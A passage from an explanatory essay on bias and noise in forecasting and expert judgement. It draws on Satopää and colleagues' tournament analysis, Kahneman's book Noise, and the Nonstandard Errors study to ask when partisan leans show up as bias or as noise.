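The bias barely increases her error here, while the noise doubles it. A stronger bias would do as much harm as the noise, because if she were certain after every first head that the second toss would be a head too, she would also score 0.25.

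### The three parameters

For real events, Satopää and colleagues imagine adding up every signal, past or future, that bears on whether an event will happen. They call the total Z*, and the event happens if Z* is above zero. A forecaster sees some of these signals along with others that are irrelevant, and arrives at a total of her own, Z. Both totals follow a bell curve, and the scale is set so that Z* has a variance of 1. The three parameters are then:

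bias = average of Z − average of Z*

information = covariance of Z with Z*

noise = variance of Z − information

Information runs from 0, for someone who knows nothing relevant, to 1, for someone who knows everything. Noise has no upper limit. A value of 1 means that irrelevant signals add as much variation to her judgement as all the relevant signals in the world add to the outcome. She turns her total into a probability with the formula

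forecast = Φ(Z / √(1 − information))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. The formula assumes that she is unaware of her own bias and noise. If she knew about them she would correct for them, and her forecasts would no longer reveal them.

Nobody can divide the error of a single forecast into bias and noise. Satopää and colleagues give the example of Nate Silver's 70 percent forecast that Hillary Clinton would win in 2016, and say we will never know whether bias or noise made it inaccurate. They therefore estimate one set of parameters for a whole group of forecasters over many questions.

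### What the tournament showed

They used yes-or-no questions that stayed open for no more than 180 days. One asked in September 2011 whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of the year, which it did not. They rearranged the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and analysed the forecasts people held 30 days before each question was resolved. Each comparison between groups covered 87 to 191 questions.

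The organisers had randomly assigned some forecasters to a course in probabilistic reasoning and some to teams whose members could debate one another's forecasts. Each year they also named the most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters" and let them work together the following year. These are the estimates for the least and most accurate groups:

| | Bias | Information | Noise | Actual Brier score |
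|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.19 |
| Superforecasters | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

About 20 percent of the possible changes happened. By the model's formulas, untrained individuals gave the possible changes an average probability of 37 percent, and superforecasters gave them 21 percent. Noise alone would have raised the untrained average to about 28 percent, because random errors have more room to push a low probability up than down, and the rest of the excess is bias. A person who gave every change a 20 percent chance would have scored 0.16, better than the untrained individuals.

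Satopää and colleagues then estimated how much a group's Brier score would improve if it had no bias, no noise and complete information. They attribute roughly 50 percent of the improvement to removing noise and 25 percent each to removing bias and completing the information. The share for noise was close to half in every comparison, but the other two shares varied more. For untrained individuals, bias accounted for 25 to 35 percent, depending on the set of questions, and missing information for 15 to 20 percent.

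These percentages are averages over different orders of improvement. Forecasters who know nothing and answer 0 or 100 percent at random, on questions where both outcomes are equally likely, would have a Brier score of 0.5. If their noise is removed first, they say 50 percent every time and score 0.25, and perfect information then lowers the score to 0. If they get perfect information first, their score stays at 0.5 because noise still determines their answers, and removing the noise then produces the whole improvement. Averaging the two orders credits noise with 0.375 and information with 0.125. An organisation that removed its analysts' noise and changed nothing else might therefore gain more or less than 50 percent.

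The same method divides up what training, teamwork and selection achieved. The figures are percentages of the Brier score that the model predicts for the less accurate group:

| | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training individuals | 0.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Training teams | 0.9 | 1.3 | 10.0 |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 3.7 | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
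| Superforecasters compared with trained teams | 10.0 | 6.4 | 16.9 |
| Superforecasters compared with untrained individuals | 15.0 | 8.1 | 23.5 |

The training was meant to reduce biases, including overconfidence and confirmation bias, but nearly all its benefit came from reducing noise. Only teamwork clearly reduced bias, perhaps because the organisers had warned the teams about groupthink and told them to take opposing arguments seriously.

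Superforecasters became slightly too sure that nothing would change in the last ten days before a question closed. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the forecasters were trying to come first. Cutting a forecast from 5 percent to 0.5 percent improves the score a little each time the event doesn't happen, and a competitor may accept the risk of a large penalty if it does. If so, scoring forecasts doesn't remove motives for bias and can even create one.

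The exact percentages are uncertain. The model's estimated parameters imply Brier scores of about 0.25 for untrained individuals and 0.13 for superforecasters, but the actual scores were 0.19 and 0.08. The model therefore gets the difference between the groups about right but makes both look less accurate than they were. Satopää and colleagues also acknowledge that their noise term might include systematic effects they did not model. But when they gave forecasters extra information, random errors or one-sided errors in a pilot experiment, the model's estimates detected each change.

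### Where a partisan error would appear

In this model, bias means overestimating or underestimating the chance of change. Partisans have no general reason to do either, because they welcome some changes and fear others. A forecaster might add 20 points to the probability of every change she hopes for and subtract 20 points from every change she fears. If she forecasts equal numbers of each, these errors average to zero. Her wishful thinking would then count as noise, even if everyone else in the tournament shared her politics and made the same errors.

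Satopää and colleagues treat the forecasters in a group as interchangeable, with the same level of bias, so their analysis would also count opposite leanings as noise. If half the group overestimated a president's chance of passing a law and the other half underestimated it, the group would appear unbiased but noisy.

They also count overconfidence as noise and reserve "bias" for forecasts that are too high or too low on average, so Tetlock's overconfident experts would add to the noise. Yet a hedgehog's overconfidence in a theory can last for decades, and it is part of what people mean when they call intellectuals biased.

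Satopää and colleagues estimated that the training reduced noise but hardly reduced bias. The course may still have made forecasters less prone to confirmation bias. Confirmation bias pushes people with different opinions in different directions, so reducing it would show up in the estimates as less noise, with little change in bias. The result fits a real reduction in noise equally well.

The tournament was also a poor place to look for partisanship. The forecasters were volunteers who knew that the organisers would score them. IARPA wanted questions on which specialised knowledge would matter as little as possible, and asked about topics such as the gap between German and Spanish bond yields, the civil war in Syria and the spread of Ebola. Few of these had much to do with the forecasters' own politics. Each question was also resolved within six months. The model assumes that, once a group's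 general level of skill is known, its forecasts on one question reveal nothing about its forecasts on another. A persistent error violates this assumption because the same mistake affects one judgement after another.

The method could detect partisan bias if researchers recorded each forecaster's party and asked questions on which the parties want different outcomes. If "yes" stood for the outcome the forecaster's party prefers, the bias parameter would measure how far she leans towards it. The result would still not separate wishes from honest beliefs about which policies work.

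### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman made a broader case for the importance of noise in *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), written with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, an interview with Nesterak, he says he suspects that noise is often a considerably more severe source of error than bias. He is mainly referring to variation between people who do the same job and should give the same answer.

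strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* summarises the three kinds that the book describes:

- **Level noise** is variation in people's average judgements. Some judges give longer sentences than others for bank robbery.
- **Pattern noise** is variation in how people respond to particular cases. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* gives the example of a generally lenient judge who is harsher than a strict colleague when the victim was especially vulnerable. It is often the largest of the three.
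- **Occasion noise** is variation in one person's judgements of the same thing, as when a radiologist reads a mammogram differently on different days.

Of these, only occasion noise is random for an individual judge. A strict judge is strict every week, and a judge who is moved by vulnerable victims will probably be moved by the next one. These differences between judges are noise for the courts as a whole because they have no common direction, but each judge still has a bias.

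A gap between Republican and Democratic economists' growth forecasts is level noise in the profession if Republicans expect more growth whoever is president, and pattern noise if they expect more only when a Republican is president. The gap could therefore count as noise in a study of the whole profession and as bias in a study of Republicans.

Sibony makes this point about companies in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. In his work on biases in business decisions, he often found their effects hard to predict because different errors pulled in different directions. He came to think that he and Kahneman were talking about the same thing. getAbstract's summary of the book, *You’ve Got a “Noise” Problem and You Don’t Even Know It*, says that people's different biases together produce noise across the system.

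To measure noise, the book recommends a "noise audit", in which many people judge the same case independently. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters' prices to differ by about 10 percent, but they differed by about 55 percent. At an investment firm, two analysts valuing the same company differed by 44 percent on average. Because an audit measures only how far people disagree, the auditors did not need to know the correct price, but they also could not tell which analysts were wrong or why. To find out how much of the disagreement came from stable personal leanings, they would have to record people's politics or whatever else might be influencing them.

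Kahneman also says in the same interview that it makes no sense to call a particular error the product of noise, because noise is a property of many judgements taken together. Bias offers a cause and often a culprit, which gives it what the book calls "explanatory charisma". This may partly explain why critics of intellectuals so readily blame partisanship. But a critic who says that a columnist has leaned the same way for twenty years is describing a bias, whether or not politics caused it, and a low share of bias in the tournament data does not refute him.

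### How a small lean can dominate a consensus

Averaging many people's judgements can produce a much more accurate estimate. In 1907 Francis Galton studied some 800 guesses of the weight of an ox. Steyvers explains that the group's middle guess was far closer than most individual guesses because some people guess too high, others too low, and many of the errors cancel. But Stafford warns in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* that averaging does not help with a bias that everyone shares.

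A lean that hardly matters in one person's work can therefore matter a lot in a group's. Suppose each forecaster's estimates of economic growth lean 0.2 points towards her party and also have a random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.6. Her mean squared error is 0.2² + 0.6², or 0.40, and the lean contributes 10 percent of it. When 20 such forecasters average their estimates, the variance from the scatter falls to 0.36/20, or 0.018. What happens to the lean depends on their politics:

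| | Error from the lean | Error from scatter | Total | Share from the lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecaster | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 10% |
| Average of 20 from one party | 0.04 | 0.018 | 0.058 | 69% |
| Average of 15 from one party and 5 from the other | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 36% |
| Average of 10 from each party | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0% |

Each forecaster in this example is just as partisan in one group as in another. When all 20 forecasters come from one party, most of the error in their consensus is partisan, although partisanship would explain little of any one member's error. Adding more people from the same party would raise the partisan share. Replacing five of the 20 with people from the other party would cut the error from the partisan lean by three quarters.

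The example assumes that the scatter is independent, which it seldom is when people use the same data and read the same journals. If a tenth of the variance in the scatter came from a faulty dataset that all 20 used, 0.036 of the error would survive averaging. The dataset would then add almost as much error to the consensus as the shared politics, and anyone who knew only that the consensus was wrong could not tell the two apart.

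Forecasts also miss because of events nobody could have foreseen, such as an earthquake or a new virus. These add the same error to everyone's forecast, so averaging doesn't reduce it. If they add 1.0 to each mean squared error in the table, the lean accounts for only about 3 percent of one forecaster's total error and 4 percent of the one-party average's. The 69 percent is the lean's share of the error that better judgement could have avoided. In economic forecasting, where both parties' forecasters make large errors in the same direction, the avoidable part may be small.

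In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues tested several ways of combining the tournament forecasts. For untrained individuals, simple averaging lowered the Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but added back about 0.02, mostly because averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 50 percent. Converting the probabilities to positions on a bell curve before averaging them largely avoided this problem, but the group's existing bias remained.

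Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, reduced bias and noise and also brought in more information. A trader who notices that the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, even when that means going against a shared opinion. Adjusting a group's new forecasts for the errors in its past ones was also effective. If a group has always overestimated change, one can lower its average forecast.

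The second method would also work on a shared partisan lean if someone had recorded the group's forecasts and could score them. Historians and columnists seldom make forecasts that can be scored. Some economists do, but a correction learned under one party's presidents may shift their forecasts in the wrong direction under the other's.

### Scatter without party politics

Before attributing disagreement among researchers to politics, we need to know how much they would disagree anyway. *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) provides a good baseline from finance. Menkveld and colleagues asked 164 research teams to test the same six hypotheses on the same 720 million records of trades in a European stock index future, covering 2002 to 2018. The topics do not divide people politically; one was whether the market had become more efficient.

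The teams also had little reason to search for an exciting result, because everyone who completed the project was guaranteed co-authorship of the published article. They may still have had other motives. A financial economist who had spent years arguing that markets are efficient, for example, would presumably want the data to support that view.

On the first hypothesis, the median estimate was that market efficiency had fallen by 1.1 percent a year. The middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points, and the middle 80 percent spanned 27.3. One team reported an increase of 74,491 percent a year. Menkveld and colleagues call the spread of estimates across teams the "nonstandard error". The standard error measures the uncertainty from having only a sample of data, and a typical team's was 2.5 points. With sampling uncertainty of that size, the middle half of estimates would span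 3.4 points, about half the spread that the teams' different choices produced.

Many of those choices were defensible. Some teams measured efficiency by comparing price movements over seconds with movements over minutes, while others compared days with months. The short intervals tended to show a decline in efficiency, and some of the longer ones showed an increase. The teams disagreed less when a hypothesis left them fewer decisions to make, as with the share of trading done on behalf of clients.

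Teams with better publication records and more experience disagreed about as much as other teams, though they produced fewer extreme results. But an increase of one standard deviation in the reproducibility of the research went with a 25 percent smaller spread of results, and the same increase in reviewers' ratings went with a 33 percent smaller spread. Most teams underestimated how far apart the results would be, so a researcher who meets a conflicting result may be too quick to suspect the other side's motives.

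In the many-analyst study of immigration, evidence of partisanship has to come from a difference between the average results of the two political sides. Wide disagreement alone is not evidence of it, because experts also disagree widely on a technical question about futures trading. Such disagreement makes a difference between the sides harder to detect, as the dispute over nine anti-immigration teams showed.

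But scatter gives a partisan more defensible results to choose from. The finance study measures how widely those results can vary, but it can't show how often anyone chooses among them for partisan reasons.

### Can there be too little noise?

Menkveld and colleagues also let the teams revise their work. The teams first received comments from two reviewers, then saw the five papers with the highest ratings, and finally could report any estimate they now believed. Over all the stages, the spread between the teams' estimates fell by 47 percent.

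This kind of agreement is an improvement if the best papers are right, but if they share a mistake, the other teams will copy it, replacing their different errors with the same one. Nobody knows the true trend in market efficiency, so the experiment cannot show whether the teams moved closer to it.

Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021) raises a similar objection to Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book. The error equation implies that people who all adopt their average opinion reduce their mean squared error, even if that average is wrong. But the equation weights errors in both directions equally, and errors in one direction are often more harmful. An engineer who overestimates the load a lift can carry does far more harm than one who underestimates it. When people don't know the direction of their shared error, some variety in their judgments may be safer than agreement.

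The equation also needs a true value, and the book's authors concede that it does not apply to evaluative judgements, such as how severe a sentence should be. Prospect notes that they nevertheless use sentencing as a leading example of noise. Much of what intellectuals write is evaluative too. Two critics who disagree about whether a tax is fair are not estimating the same quantity, so averaging their opinions would not bring anyone closer to a fact.

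Andrew Gelman, in *Gaurav Sood's review of the book Noise by Kahneman et al*, endorses Sood's complaint that the book's recommendations rest on a selective and uncritical reading of often weak studies, including one on whether diners notice calories more when the number is printed to the left of the food. Gelman thinks the subject is important, but he finds it odd that people writing about noise in human judgement paid so little attention to noise in psychological research, which is itself a product of human judgement. Kahneman himself called the book premature, explaining that he had begun work on noise in his eighties and could not wait twenty years. These criticisms weaken some of the book's claims about what causes noise and how to reduce it, but they don't change how much the insurance company's underwriters were found to disagree.

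One of Gelman's readers argued that people who assess risks ought to differ, since otherwise they will all make the same mistake at once. In *An exchange of letters on the role of noise in collective intelligence*, Kahneman, Krakauer and colleagues (2022) discuss the related question of whether noise hinders groups or helps them find good solutions.

The example of the 20 forecasters shows why members of a profession cannot judge their accuracy by how well they agree. Individual forecasts in the evenly divided group have a variance of 0.40, because the two parties' opposite leans add to the scatter. In the one-party group the variance is 0.36. The one-party group would therefore do better in a noise audit, although the error of its average forecast is more than three times as large.
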